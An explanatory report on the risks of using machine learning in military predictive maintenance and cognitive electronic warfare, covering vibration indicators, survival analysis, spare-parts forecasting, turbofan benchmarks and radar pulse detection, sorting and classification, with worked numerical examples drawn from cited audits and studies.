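# Predictive maintenance and cognitive electronic warfare: the risks of relying on learned systems in military logistics and sensing

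## What do these systems do, and what do they have in common?

Predictive maintenance means servicing or replacing a part when data on its condition or history suggest that it will soon fail. Electronic warfare is the military use of electromagnetic energy, mostly radio waves, to detect, disrupt, deceive or protect radars, radios and other devices. In cognitive electronic warfare, software assesses the signals, chooses the responses and learns from their results. Armed forces are bringing machine learning into both fields, using software that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The mechanics and aircrews who use the results may both have to act on a conclusion about something they cannot see or hear.

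*Military Readiness* (2022), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a case in which sensors on an Army AH-64 Apache attack helicopter detected a malfunction in a nose gearbox, which carries power from an engine towards the rotors. Army officials thought that the gearbox might have failed within a few hours, and the head of Army Aviation and Missile Command said that the warning may have saved two lives and the aircraft. Acting on such a warning means removing a part that still works, or appears to. But US military units generally have to hand in a broken part before they get a replacement, so the Air Force and Navy had to arrange exceptions for their trials of predictive maintenance. Removing the gearbox also makes the prediction hard to check, because a mechanic who opens it may find a cracked gear but cannot tell when it would have broken.

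Now suppose an aircrew is flying near a defended coast when their receiver picks up radio pulses that match no radar on file. Software labels the source a hostile missile battery's radar and recommends jamming it. The crew cannot judge the pulses for themselves. The source might be the battery, a new harbour radar, or an allied ship with equipment nobody told them about. If they turn away and no missile comes, they still do not know whether the label was right.

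### Reactive, preventive and predictive maintenance

The US Department of Defense spends nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining its weapon systems. GAO uses a vehicle's tyre to explain the different approaches to maintenance. Under reactive maintenance, the crew replace the tyre after it fails. A failure at speed may damage the suspension and injure people, and after a failure somewhere remote the service may have to send out both parts and specialists. Under preventive maintenance, the crew replace the tyre every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its state, so they throw away some good tyres and may still drive on a few bad ones. Under predictive maintenance, they use sensor readings and past records to time the replacement for when the tyre is worn but has not yet failed.

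None of these approaches suits every part. Maintainers can let a reading lamp burn out before replacing it, but they have to repair or replace a helicopter's gearbox before it fails. GAO notes that a single weapon system may use all three approaches, depending on what each costs and what it avoids. A service may have to pay for monitoring equipment, data storage, analysis and training before prediction saves any money.

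Predictive maintenance does not require machine learning, as GAO points out. A mechanic can predict when a tyre will wear out by measuring its tread every month, plotting the figures and extending the line to the minimum safe depth. Predictive maintenance does not always require new sensors either. The US Air Force's older aircraft have few sensors, so it draws on historical data to compensate. Condition monitoring is the measurement of vibration, temperature, metal debris in the oil and similar signs of a machine's health. It can also be done without machine learning, as with an alarm that sounds when oil passes a fixed temperature.

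Learned models become attractive when there are too many readings for a person to review, or when the signs of a fault lie in a combination of readings. Navy officials told GAO that they had increased some shipboard readings from once an hour to once a second, which produces 3,600 times as much data.

### Radar pulses and the three tasks of electronic warfare

A radar sends out a short burst of radio energy, called a pulse, and calculates the distance to an object from the time the echo takes to return. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, so the distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light. An echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from an object about 150 kilometres away.

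*Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study that the US Air Force commissioned from the research organisation RAND, begins its history of electronic warfare with Chain Home, the British radar network of 1938. Chain Home operated at 20 to 30 megahertz and sent 25 pulses a second, each lasting 20 millionths of a second, so it was transmitting for only one two-thousandth of the time. Anyone else listening to a radar can characterise it by figures like these, and electronic warfare starts from that fact.

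US doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-85* (2020), divides electronic warfare into support, attack and protection. Electromagnetic support means searching for, intercepting, identifying and locating sources of radiation, so that a commander can recognise a threat at once and avoid or target it. Electromagnetic attack uses electromagnetic energy, or missiles that home in on a radar's transmissions, to degrade or destroy an enemy's ability to fight. Jamming is a form of attack that deliberately transmits or reflects energy to limit the enemy's use of the spectrum, for instance by masking a radar's echoes with noise. Electromagnetic protection keeps one's own equipment working despite such attacks. For example, a radio can hop between frequencies, and a radar can vary the interval between its pulses.

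A jammer that blinds a missile's guidance radar to save the aircraft carrying the jammer counts as attack rather than protection, even though its purpose is defensive. Not all writers follow this convention. Vedula and colleagues, for example, list flares under protection.

### Threat libraries and the signals that defeat them

Aircraft receivers have traditionally identified radars using a threat library, a stored list of known emitters (devices that send out radio energy), their signal characteristics and the prepared responses to them. The receiver looks for bursts of power in the frequency bands where radars are expected. It describes each burst with numbers, such as average frequency, pulse length and pulse repetition rate, and software compares these with the library. A clear match gives the crew the radar's name and perhaps a countermeasure. The receiver records signals that match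 only partly or not at all so that analysts can study them later.

Suppose the library lists a radar that transmits at 9.4 gigahertz and sends 1,000 pulses a second, each lasting a millionth of a second. A receiver that measures 9.41 gigahertz and 998 pulses a second will find the entry if its tolerances allow for small errors. If the radar moves to 9.9 gigahertz and starts to vary the gap between its pulses, the comparison fails, even though it is the same radar and just as dangerous.

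Vedula and colleagues call this kind of identification a "memory game". Skilled operators once did it by hand, searching printed tables that intelligence analysts had compiled from earlier encounters. This worked because a radar's signal depended on its hardware. Changing the signal could mean swapping circuit boards, and most radars changed slowly, over decades. Engineers later made the signals more elaborate, and receivers went from recording a handful of characteristics to as many as hundreds, but identification still meant looking signals up.

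Software has weakened the link between the signal and the hardware. A software-defined radar can generate waveforms that nobody has recorded and switch rapidly between them. Some modern radars also spread or encode their energy in ways that make them hard to tell from commercial communications. Operators may also vary a signal without intending to defeat the library. US doctrine recommends changing frequency and pulse interval to protect against jamming, and the same changes leave an opponent's receiver without a match.

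An armed force can also hide a signal by not using it. Wartime reserve modes are signal characteristics and operating procedures that it keeps back for war or an emergency, because an opponent who knew them in advance could exploit or neutralise them. *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems*, a paper from the German electronic test equipment manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz, says that others seldom, if ever, intercept these modes beforehand. A library built from past encounters is therefore unlikely to contain them, and a system that relies on the library has no prepared response to a signal that isn't in it.

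Analysts can add new entries, but slowly. Vedula and colleagues conclude that the most agile radars call for a reaction within seconds or minutes, but the experts they interviewed estimated that preparing a library update takes up to a week in an emergency and about six months on average. Even large errors in these estimates would not close the gap. Faster updates would also not help the first crew to encounter a reserve mode. These are the arguments for cognitive electronic warfare, in which software on the aircraft analyses the unfamiliar signal and works out a response in flight.

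### Some terms from machine learning

Training data are the examples from which a learning system derives its rules. For a gearbox monitor, they might be vibration recordings, each labelled with what mechanics found when they opened the gearbox. Gaps in the examples matter as much as their contents. Rohde & Schwarz's *Testing Cognitive Radar Systems* (2022), a sponsored article, notes that real-world recordings are unlikely ever to include wartime reserve modes, and recommends adding simulated signals. The company sells equipment for that purpose. The advice may still be sound, but a simulated reserve mode is an engineer's guess at what an opponent has chosen to hide.

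Ground truth is the actual state of affairs, which people can use to measure how accurate a system's output is. If a sensor warns of a fault in a gearbox, a crack that a mechanic finds on opening it is ground truth, but a second warning from the same sensor is not.

A false alarm is a warning about a part that turns out to be sound, such as a gearbox that a mechanic opens and finds undamaged. A miss is a fault that gets no warning, such as a gearbox that cracks without being flagged. How often each occurs depends partly on how rare the fault is. If five of a fleet's 1,000 gearboxes are about to fail, a monitor that catches four of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the sound ones will produce about fourteen warnings. About ten of those will be false, and mechanics will open that many sound gearboxes. The aircraft with the fifth failing gearbox will keep flying.

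People who receive too many bad warnings stop acting on them. Officials told GAO that in the Navy's first shipboard demonstration of predictive maintenance, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because incorrect algorithms had made them sceptical. The crew acted on prompts more often in a second demonstration on the same ship, after engineers had corrected the algorithms. But the Navy coached the crew at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better predictions.

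A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. If it gives each of 200 gearboxes a 10% chance of failing within 50 flying hours, about 20 should fail. If only two fail, the model has overstated the risk tenfold, even if it ranked the gearboxes in the right order. The obvious check is to leave the gearboxes in place and count the failures, but nobody can do that with a part this critical.

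Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. For example, a vibration monitor might be trained on helicopters in a mild, damp climate and then used in a desert, where sand wears the same parts differently. The baseline it learned for normal vibration would no longer fit, even though the software had not changed.

### Where the two uses meet and where they part

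Both kinds of system analyze signals that people cannot sense. An experienced mechanic can hear some faults, but not a slight change in one frequency of a gearbox's vibration, and no pilot can sense a radar pulse. In both uses, the events that matter most are rare, so the training data contain many examples of healthy gearboxes and familiar radars but very few of failing gearboxes and unfamiliar radars.

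In both fields, people find out late, if at all, whether the system was right. Mechanics can check a prediction by taking the gearbox apart, but an aircrew can rarely inspect the radar that their receiver identified. The effect of jamming is even harder to establish. If a radar stops tracking the aircraft, the jamming may have worked, or the operator may have turned the radar off. If it keeps tracking, the operator may have countered the jamming by changing frequency, which trained crews are expected to do, according to *JP 3-85*.

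Predictive maintenance leaves far more time for human judgment than electronic warfare does. A maintenance warning usually gives people hours or days to repeat a measurement, consult an engineer or keep the aircraft on the ground. Radar pulses may arrive a thousandth of a second apart, and a jammer has to respond to them in fractions of a second. A person can approve the jammer's use beforehand or switch it off afterwards, but cannot review each of its choices.

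Finally, sand, heat and hard flying can make a gearbox depart from the pattern a model has learned, but it does not start to fail in a new way because a monitor has become good at detecting the old one. An opposing radar crew, however, has every reason to change its signals once a learned system can recognise them. Rohde & Schwarz suggest that a radar in a reserve mode might even detect that it faces a learning system and keep altering its signal in response, though they give no recorded instance of this.

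## How does a learned system predict that a part will fail?

Sensors on a helicopter gearbox record its vibration and the metal particles that its gears and bearings shed into the oil. Software cleans the recordings and reduces them to a few numbers, which engineers call condition indicators. A model turns the indicators into a probability of failure or an estimate of remaining useful life, which is the running time left before the part no longer meets its requirement. If that result crosses a threshold, a maintainer receives a work order to inspect or replace the gearbox.

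### Cleaning the signal

Engineers measure vibration by bolting an accelerometer to the gearbox's casing, where it records acceleration thousands of times a second. Suppose one shaft turns 100 times a second and carries a gear with 30 teeth. The teeth mesh 3,000 times a second, so even a healthy gearbox vibrates strongly at 3,000 hertz. A cracked tooth adds a small jolt once per turn to a recording that also contains vibration from the engine, the rotors and the other shafts.

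Engineers often isolate the jolt by cutting the recording into pieces exactly one turn long and averaging them point by point. Vibration that repeats with every turn of this shaft remains, and most of the rest cancels out. Random noise falls by a factor of the square root of the number of turns, so averaging 100 turns cuts it to a tenth. But the rollers in a bearing do not repeat their positions with each turn of the shaft, so averaging also removes most signs of a worn bearing. Engineers have to look for those signs in the discarded part of the signal.

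A gearbox also vibrates more in a steep climb than in a hover, so comparing readings from two flights is of little use unless both were taken at similar power and speed or the software corrects for the difference.

Some of the data may never reach the model. Baker, Nixon and colleagues (2020), in *Degrader Analysis for Diagnostic and Predictive Capabilities*, compared recordings from two US Navy machines, a high-pressure air compressor and a new unit that removes carbon dioxide from the air. At least three-quarters of the new unit's readings came one second apart. The compressor's readings had a median gap of 21 minutes, and a few very long gaps raised the mean to more than three hours. Equipment at sea is often out of contact with the shore, and readings are often dropped when crews transfer its data to a central store. A compressor fault that developed in ten minutes could fall between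 two readings, where no model could detect it.

### Vibration and oil-debris indicators

The root mean square (RMS) measures the overall strength of the vibration. For n readings x₁ to xₙ, each measured from their average:

RMS = √[(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n]

The root mean square (RMS) of a vibration signal is calculated from squared readings, so upward and downward movements don't cancel. RMS rises when damage affects the gearbox's motion as a whole, as with wear across many teeth or an unbalanced shaft. It responds weakly to a single chipped tooth, because the jolt lasts for only a small part of each turn.

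Kurtosis measures how much of the signal comes from rare, sharp peaks:

Kurtosis = [(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + … + xₙ⁴) / n] / RMS⁴

The fourth power gives large readings far more weight than small ones. Dividing by RMS⁴ removes the effect of the vibration's overall strength, so doubling every reading leaves kurtosis unchanged. Random vibration with a bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A chipped tooth or a pit in a bearing produces sharp knocks, which raise the kurtosis.

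For example, a healthy gearbox might produce 1,000 readings with an RMS of 1 g (the acceleration due to gravity) and a kurtosis of 3. The table shows the results of changing these readings in three ways. Half of the peaks point up and half point down, and the remaining readings keep their original spread.

| Change to the readings | RMS | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 g | 3.0 |
| General wear doubles every reading | 2.0 g | 3.0 |
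| A chipped tooth turns 10 readings into peaks of 6 g | 1.2 g | 8.7 |
| Spreading damage turns 300 readings into peaks of 6 g | 3.4 g | 3.0 |

Kurtosis gives an earlier warning of the chipped tooth than RMS does. As the damage spreads, though, the knocks become so common that they no longer stand out, and kurtosis falls back to its healthy value. By then RMS is more than three times its healthy value, but maintainers who followed kurtosis alone might conclude that the gearbox had recovered.

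Some oil-debris sensors catch steel particles on a magnet, and others count particles as the oil flows past a coil. A rising count suggests that the surface of a gear or bearing is flaking. But a crack can grow through the body of a gear without shedding much metal, so clean oil does not prove that the gear is sound.

### Anomaly detection and failure classification

In anomaly detection, a model learns the normal pattern from healthy machines and flags departures from it. The simplest version sets a limit for each indicator separately. A better one also uses the relations between indicators. Suppose a gearbox's vibration and oil temperature normally rise and fall together as the load changes, with a correlation r of 0.9. If a reading lies a standard deviations above average in vibration and b in temperature, its squared distance from normal is:

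D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

A vibration or temperature reading 1.5 standard deviations from average would not look alarming on its own. When both are that far above average, D² is about 2.4. If the readings have a bell-shaped spread, about three in ten healthy readings lie at least that far out. When vibration is 1.5 standard deviations above average and temperature is 1.5 below, D² is 45, and a healthy gearbox would produce a value that high less than once in a billion readings.

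Engineers can train such a model without examples of failure. Baker and colleagues point out that this suits new equipment such as the carbon dioxide unit, for which fault data are usually unavailable. They add that identifying the fault or estimating remaining useful life is difficult from healthy data alone. The gearbox with the strange combination of readings, for example, might have a failing bearing or a loose sensor.

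Failure classification requires examples of both outcomes. Engineers label past readings according to whether the part failed within some period, such as the next 50 flying hours, and the model learns which readings preceded failure. One standard method, logistic regression, adds up weighted indicators to give a score s, then converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

If the score were 0.5 times the kurtosis minus 6.5, a healthy gearbox with a kurtosis of 3 would have a 0.7% chance of failing in the period. The gearbox with the newly chipped tooth, at 8.7, would have about a 10% chance. These weights are invented, and in practice the computer chooses weights that fit the labelled examples.

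The labels come largely from maintenance records and logbooks. The Dutch aerospace research centre NLR (2021) combined component histories, flight data and maintenance records to classify failures of two replaceable aircraft components. It evaluated supervised methods, which learn from labels, and unsupervised methods, which look for patterns without them. A supervised classifier needs examples of each way the part can fail. Baker and colleagues report that failure data for the Navy's air compressor were too scarce or too poor for the analysis the engineers wanted.

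### Survival analysis and parts removed early

A classifier with a 50-hour window treats a part that failed after 51 hours the same as one that ran for another 2,000. Survival analysis uses the length of each life instead. If T is the age at which a part fails, the survival function is the probability that it lasts beyond age t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard function h(t) is the rate of failure at age t among parts that have survived that long. If f(t) is the probability density of failure at age t, then:

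h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

S(t) = exp[−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du]

Maintainers mostly want to know whether a part that has reached age t will fail in the next w hours. The probability that it will is 1 − S(t + w) / S(t), where S is the survival function. Suppose that for a type of gearbox S(t) is exp[−(t / 5,000)³], with t in flying hours, so that the hazard rises with age. A gearbox that has run for 1,000 hours has a 0.13% chance of failing in the next 50 hours, and one that has run for 3,000 hours has a 1.1% chance.

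The same calculation can include sensor readings as a multiplier on the hazard. If a raised kurtosis multiplied the hazard by eight, the 1,000-hour gearbox would have about a 1% chance of failing in the next 50 hours, almost as high as the older gearbox's chance with normal readings. A part's expected remaining life is the area under the survival curve beyond its present age, t, divided by S(t).

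Flying hours may be the wrong measure of age for parts that wear mainly during take-off and landing. *Sortie-based aircraft component demand rate to predict requirements* compares flying hours with sorties, or individual flights, as predictors of demand for US Air Force parts. Flying hours gave better forecasts for fleets that make few sorties, such as the B-52 bomber. The study recommends using more than one forecasting technique across the service's fleets. Its data covered 14 years but came only as annual figures, and data-entry errors made some observations unusable.

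Most gearboxes in a well-run fleet never fail in service, because mechanics remove them first. The records might show that a gearbox lasted at least 2,000 hours, but not when it would have failed. Statisticians call such lifetimes censored, and survival analysis uses the partial information they contain. In the calculation that fits the model, a part that failed at age t contributes f(t), the probability density of failure at that age, and a part that mechanics removed at age c contributes S(c), the probability of lasting beyond that age.

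Suppose two of five gearboxes fail, at 1,000 and 1,500 hours, and mechanics remove the other three in working order at 2,000 hours. If the hazard is constant, the correct estimate of the average life is the total running time divided by the number of failures, which is 8,500 hours divided by two, or 4,250 hours. Ignoring the three removals would give 1,250 hours, and counting them as failures would give 1,700.

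The estimate of 4,250 hours assumes that the mechanics removed the three gearboxes for reasons unrelated to how soon they would fail. That assumption is reasonable when mechanics replace parts on a fixed schedule, but not under predictive maintenance, because they then remove the parts that seem closest to failure. If all three gearboxes were within a few hours of breaking, the true average life was about 1,700 hours, and the estimate is 2.5 times that figure. So a fleet that acts on its model's warnings gradually biases the data that engineers would use to re-estimate the model, unless someone inspects the removed parts and records their condition.

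### NASA's simulated engines

Researchers who want complete histories, from new engine to failure, often use simulated data. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) calls NASA's simulated C-MAPSS data the de facto benchmark for predicting the remaining life of turbofans, the jet engines that most airliners use. The data date from 2008, and each row holds an engine number, a count of operating cycles, three operating settings and 21 sensor readings.

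The training engines run until they fail. The test engines' histories stop earlier, and the model must estimate how many cycles each engine had left at its last reading. In the simplest of the four sets, FD001, the training engines last between 128 and 362 cycles. Researchers score a model by its root-mean-square error, the RMS of the differences between predicted and actual remaining life. The table gives the lowest errors from a comparison of methods in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025).

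| Set | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Types of fault | Lowest error (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | about 11.3 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 | 14.8 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 | about 11.3 |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | 2 | 14.3 |

An error of 11 cycles is small compared with a life of 128 to 362 cycles, but much of the recent work covers only the easier sets. *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) uses only FD001 to save time and computing costs, and the asymmetric-loss study also uses only that set. *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026) adds FD003, which has a second type of fault but still only one operating condition. Military aircraft fly at many heights, speeds and loads, so FD002 and FD004 are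 closer to the problem their maintainers face.

Root-mean-square error also treats early and late predictions alike. A model that estimates 10 remaining cycles for an engine with 30 left has the same error as one that estimates 30 for an engine with 10 left. The first mistake wastes some of the engine's life, and the second may lead maintainers to leave it in service until it fails. An asymmetric loss addresses this by penalising errors in one direction more heavily during training. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) instead compares models tuned for one objective with models tuned for several at once. The 2025 comparison reports higher overall errors for its own model than for specialised methods on some sets, but argues that its model does better in the safety-critical range and also estimates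 uncertainty.

The simulated records are also tidier than real ones. Every training engine runs until it fails, so no training record is censored, or cut off before failure. To imitate industrial data, *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations* (2026) had to add irregular gaps between readings, whereas the Navy's compressor data already had them.

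The benchmark also does not label which type of fault developed in each engine of FD003 and FD004. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) therefore used an algorithm to sort the engines into two groups by their sensor histories, and scored its predictions against those groups. A high score shows only that the predictions agree with the algorithm's groups, which may not match the actual faults.

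NASA's newer N-CMAPSS data cover complete flights, including climb, cruise and descent. The review *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) lists three of the N-CMAPSS datasets. The first has 48,773 training samples, but they come from only six engines, with four more used for testing. A model can learn how one engine aged from thousands of its readings, but it learns little from them about how much engines differ. These data are also simulated, so a good score on them is evidence about the method but doesn't show how well it would work on any real fleet.

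### When to replace the part

A probability becomes a work order only after someone chooses a threshold. Suppose that replacing the gearbox early costs $50,000, including the life that remained in it, and that a failure in flight costs $5 million. Let p be the probability that the gearbox fails before the next opportunity to replace it. Leaving it in place has an expected cost of p × $5 million. Replacement is cheaper when:

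p > $50,000 / $5,000,000 = 1%

Under this rule, mechanics would replace the example gearbox at 3,000 hours, when its chance of failing in the next 50 hours is 1.1%, but not at 1,000 hours. The rule assumes that a new gearbox adds no comparable risk and that a spare is available.

Suppose the model gives a 0.5% probability of failure. The expected cost of leaving the gearbox in place appears to be $25,000, so the maintainers leave it. If the true probability is 3%, the expected cost is $150,000, which is $100,000 more than replacing it. The opposite error costs less. If the model gives 3% and the true probability is 0.5%, the maintainers spend $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $25,000, a net loss of $25,000.

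The rule depends on the probability itself, so calibration matters, especially near the threshold. Confusing 0.5% with 3% changes the decision, while confusing 20% with 40% would not. The root-mean-square errors on NASA's engines do not show whether a model's probabilities are calibrated.

The threshold also depends on what a service includes in the cost of a failure. If it counts possible crew deaths and values the loss at $50 million, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and even the 1,000-hour gearbox qualifies for replacement. With a lower threshold, mechanics open more gearboxes that have nothing wrong with them.

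In practice, the threshold may apply to an indicator rather than a probability. The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the right fit for predictive military maintenance?* cites a report by the Defense Department's Inspector General in which an Army official describes software on the UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter. The software compares trends in a part's condition with maintenance thresholds, so maintainers can replace the part when its trend turns bad. Such a threshold still implies a balance between the cost of early replacement and the cost of failure, even if nobody has written the figures down.

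### Predicting which spares to pack

A unit can't carry out a work order to replace a gearbox if it has no spare, so planners need to forecast failures across a whole fleet. They can do this using records of how often units have needed each part. The US Air Force deploys flying units with readiness spares packages meant to keep them supplied for 30 days. Packing too few parts can leave aircraft unable to fly, but extra parts waste money.

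According to Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024), the Air Force decides which parts to pack by using the aircraft sustainability model, which the Logistics Management Institute created in the 1970s for an earlier kind of war reserve kit. The model first predicts how many of each part will fail within 30 days. It then compares those failures with the stock on the shelf to estimate backorders (requests that a unit cannot fill) and calculates how many aircraft those backorders will ground. Finally, it ranks possible purchases by how much each would increase the number of available aircraft.

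For the first step, as Aerospace & Defense Technology explains, the software uses a Poisson distribution. This gives the probability of each number of failures when they occur independently at a steady average rate. If the mean is m, the probability of exactly k failures is:

P(k) = mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!

Suppose a unit needs an average of two replacements for a part every 30 days. The probabilities of needing zero through five replacements add up to 98%, so a package with five spares will run short about once in 60 deployments.

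In the RAND study *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) tested whether machine learning could improve on this first step, using the A-10C ground-attack aircraft as a test case. They built several models, tested them on historical data, and compared them with the Air Force's existing software.

The existing process predicted failures poorly for many parts. The machine-learning model predicted them better, which made it much more cost-effective. But when the researchers updated the existing process with data, it performed nearly as well as the machine-learning model. This suggests that much of the improvement came simply from using the maintenance records, and that the Air Force could get it without replacing the Poisson calculation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that machine learning can help case by case, and recommend extending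 their trial models to other aircraft one part and one platform at a time.

The data were hard to extract. The Air Force designed its maintenance databases for running maintenance, not for studying it afterwards, so analysts had to write scripts and work through drop-down lists and nested menus to get the records, and then clean them. The researchers think machine learning is practical only as a proof of concept until the Air Force automates access to the data. In August 2026, Air Force officials still described most of the service's AI maintenance and sustainment efforts as experiments or market research (DefenseScoop, 2026).

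Zhang and colleagues would also use machine learning only to predict failures, and let the existing software choose which depot should send which parts to which base. Dividing a part's failures among many depots and bases would leave too few in each group for a model to learn from.

Other tests on real demand records have had mixed results, and sparse data account for much of the difficulty. *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning* (Posadas, Kruger and colleagues, 2020), a study for LMI (formerly the Logistics Management Institute), evaluated a wide range of techniques and found that sparse data limited their success. *Forecasting Intermittent Demand for Aircraft Spare Parts using Machine Learning* (Almeida, 2025) had a better result with ten years of monthly records for 2,428 kinds of part from the Brazilian Air Force's T-27 Tucano aircraft. Demand for many of these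 parts was intermittent, with long runs of months at zero and then a sudden burst.

Almeida compared three traditional forecasting methods with a neural network and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. He scored each method mainly by mean absolute scaled error, which divides the average error of its forecasts by that of a naive forecast, such as assuming that next month will match this one. XGBoost had the lowest median error. The best traditional method did little better than the naive forecast, and the Brazilian Air Force's own method, a 24-month moving average, reacted slowly to change.

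The neural network did worse than the other methods because there was too little data on each part. XGBoost learned from patterns across different parts, which occasionally let it predict a burst in demand for one of them. Using machine learning was evidently not enough to ensure good forecasts, since one of Almeida's two learned models was the best of the five and the other was among the worst.

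War may change demand. In past conflicts, demand from US fighter units seldom matched what peacetime planners predicted. Zhang and colleagues doubt whether packages based on peacetime data would be adequate in wartime, and conclude that AI cannot make up for the scarcity of wartime data. They also found that the models could not estimate truly rare events, which may become more common in war.

Suppose heavier flying doubles the mean demand for the part in the example, from two to four in 30 days. Five spares are then enough only 79% of the time, and the unit would need eight to get back to about 98%. Expected backorders rise from 0.02 to 0.41. Software that still assumes a mean of two would also rank purchases wrongly. It would calculate that a sixth spare raises the chance of having enough by only about one percentage point, when the true gain is ten, and would probably spend the money on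 something else.

For parts that fail rarely and unpredictably, the researchers suggest training the model to err towards predicting too many failures, relying on the Poisson distribution's tendency to overpredict, or using survival analysis to predict the time to failure. They also note regular retraining could help a model adapt during a war. But planners must choose spares for the first 30 days before the unit has any wartime failures to train the model on.

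## How does a cognitive electronic warfare system identify a signal and choose a response?

Suppose again that an aircrew near a defended coast picks up pulses from a radar that nobody has recorded. The receiver detects the pulses among the noise and measures them. Software then separates them from the pulses of other radars, classifies their source, chooses a response and judges whether it worked. A system with a fixed threat library follows most of the same steps using rules that engineers and analysts wrote beforehand. A learned system can replace some or all of those rules with models. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme to generate responses to unknown radars in real time.

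### Detecting and measuring pulses

A receiver always picks up some noise, at least from its own electronics, so it reports a pulse only when the power it measures exceeds a threshold. For the usual kind of random noise, the chance that one measurement exceeds k times the average noise power is e⁻ᵏ. With a threshold of 10 times the average, a receiver that takes a million independent measurements a second would produce about 45 false alarms a second. A threshold of 14 times the average would cut that to less than one a second, but the receiver would miss more weak pulses.

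A fixed-library system uses a rule of this kind, often with a threshold that rises and falls with the surrounding noise. Engineers can instead train a detector on recordings with and without pulses to respond to the pattern a weak pulse makes across many measurements. Someone still has to choose how strong the evidence must be before the detector reports a pulse.

The receiver then describes each pulse with five numbers: its arrival time, frequency, length, direction and strength. Engineers call this list a pulse descriptor word. A fixed-library system usually keeps only the descriptors, but a learned one may also use the raw samples. Each sample is a pair of numbers, I and Q, which together give the wave's amplitude and its phase (the point it has reached in its cycle):

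amplitude = √(I² + Q²)

phase = the angle of the point (I, Q)

If I is 3 and Q is 4, the amplitude is 5 and the phase is about 53 degrees. How fast the phase changes gives the frequency. A pulse that lasts 10 millionths of a second, sampled 50 million times a second, produces 500 pairs of I and Q values, or 1,000 numbers, compared with five in the descriptor. The extra numbers show how the signal changes within the pulse. Southwest Research Institute's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, in which the developer describes its own work, presents the move from descriptors to learning on radio signals as an advance.

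### Sorting pulses by source

Pulses from different radars arrive mixed together. Suppose one radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds (millionths of a second), starting at 0, and another sends one every 700, starting at 100. The receiver records pulses at 0, 100, 800, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,200, 2,900 and 3,000 microseconds, but the arrival times aren't marked with which radar sent each pulse.

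The traditional method is to measure the gaps between all pairs of pulses and count how often each gap occurs. Here a gap of 700 occurs four times, gaps of 1,000 and 1,400 occur three times each, and no other gap occurs more than twice. Software can discard 1,400 because it is twice 700, which leaves 700 and 1,000, the true intervals. The method works as long as the radars pulse at regular intervals. If the second radar varies its interval at random by a tenth, its gaps spread over many values and the peak at 700 disappears. Missing or stray pulses also weaken the peaks.

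A learned system can instead use a neural network, a chain of simple calculations that each multiply their inputs by adjustable weights, add the results and pass the total through a fixed curve. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Agnihotri and Kaur (2026), in *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, trained a network to turn each pulse's descriptor into 128 numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. Training moves pulses from the same emitter closer together and pulses from different emitters further apart. A separate algorithm then finds dense groups of pulses and treats isolated ones as clutter.

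This arrangement does not require the number of emitters present. Earlier networks, which assigned every pulse to one of a fixed set of emitters, needed that number and had no category for a new emitter.

Agnihotri and Kaur tested their network on the Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset, which the Alan Turing Institute in London released because real military recordings are usually classified. Each test window held 256 pulses from about nine emitters on average. The best version scored 0.58 on F1, which combines precision (the share of a group's pulses that belong there) with recall (the share of an emitter's pulses that the group contains):

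F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 70% and a recall of 50% would give this score, and perfect sorting would give 1. So a recent learned method makes many errors in crowded conditions, even on simulated data. On simpler simulated streams, the same version scored 0.80 with 10% of the pulses missing and 0.75 with 30% missing.

In a separate comparison of ways to represent time, F1 was 0.87 when the network received actual arrival times and only 0.37 when it received each pulse's position in the sequence. Much of the evidence is in the gaps between pulses, as in the traditional method, and numbering the pulses in order discards those gaps.

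The software took 17 milliseconds to sort one window of pulses and spent nearly nine-tenths of that time finding the groups. At that rate, it could sort about 15,000 pulses a second, enough for fifteen radars that each send 1,000 a second. But each radar would send another 17 pulses while the software sorted one window, so the system could not wait for a new sorting before responding to every pulse.

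### Classifying the signal

Once the software has separated one emitter's pulses, a fixed-library system compares their measurements with its entries. *Convolutional Neural Network Approach for Emitter Association using Channel Identification* (2024) distinguishes this traditional method from two learned ones. In the first, engineers give a learning system the features that experts already use, such as those in the descriptor. In the second, a neural network finds its own features in the raw samples.

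Most of the published tests measure whether a system can identify a signal's type of modulation, meaning the way the transmitter deliberately varies the signal's frequency, phase or strength. Many different radars can use the same type, so a correct answer narrows the list of candidates but doesn't identify which radar is transmitting.

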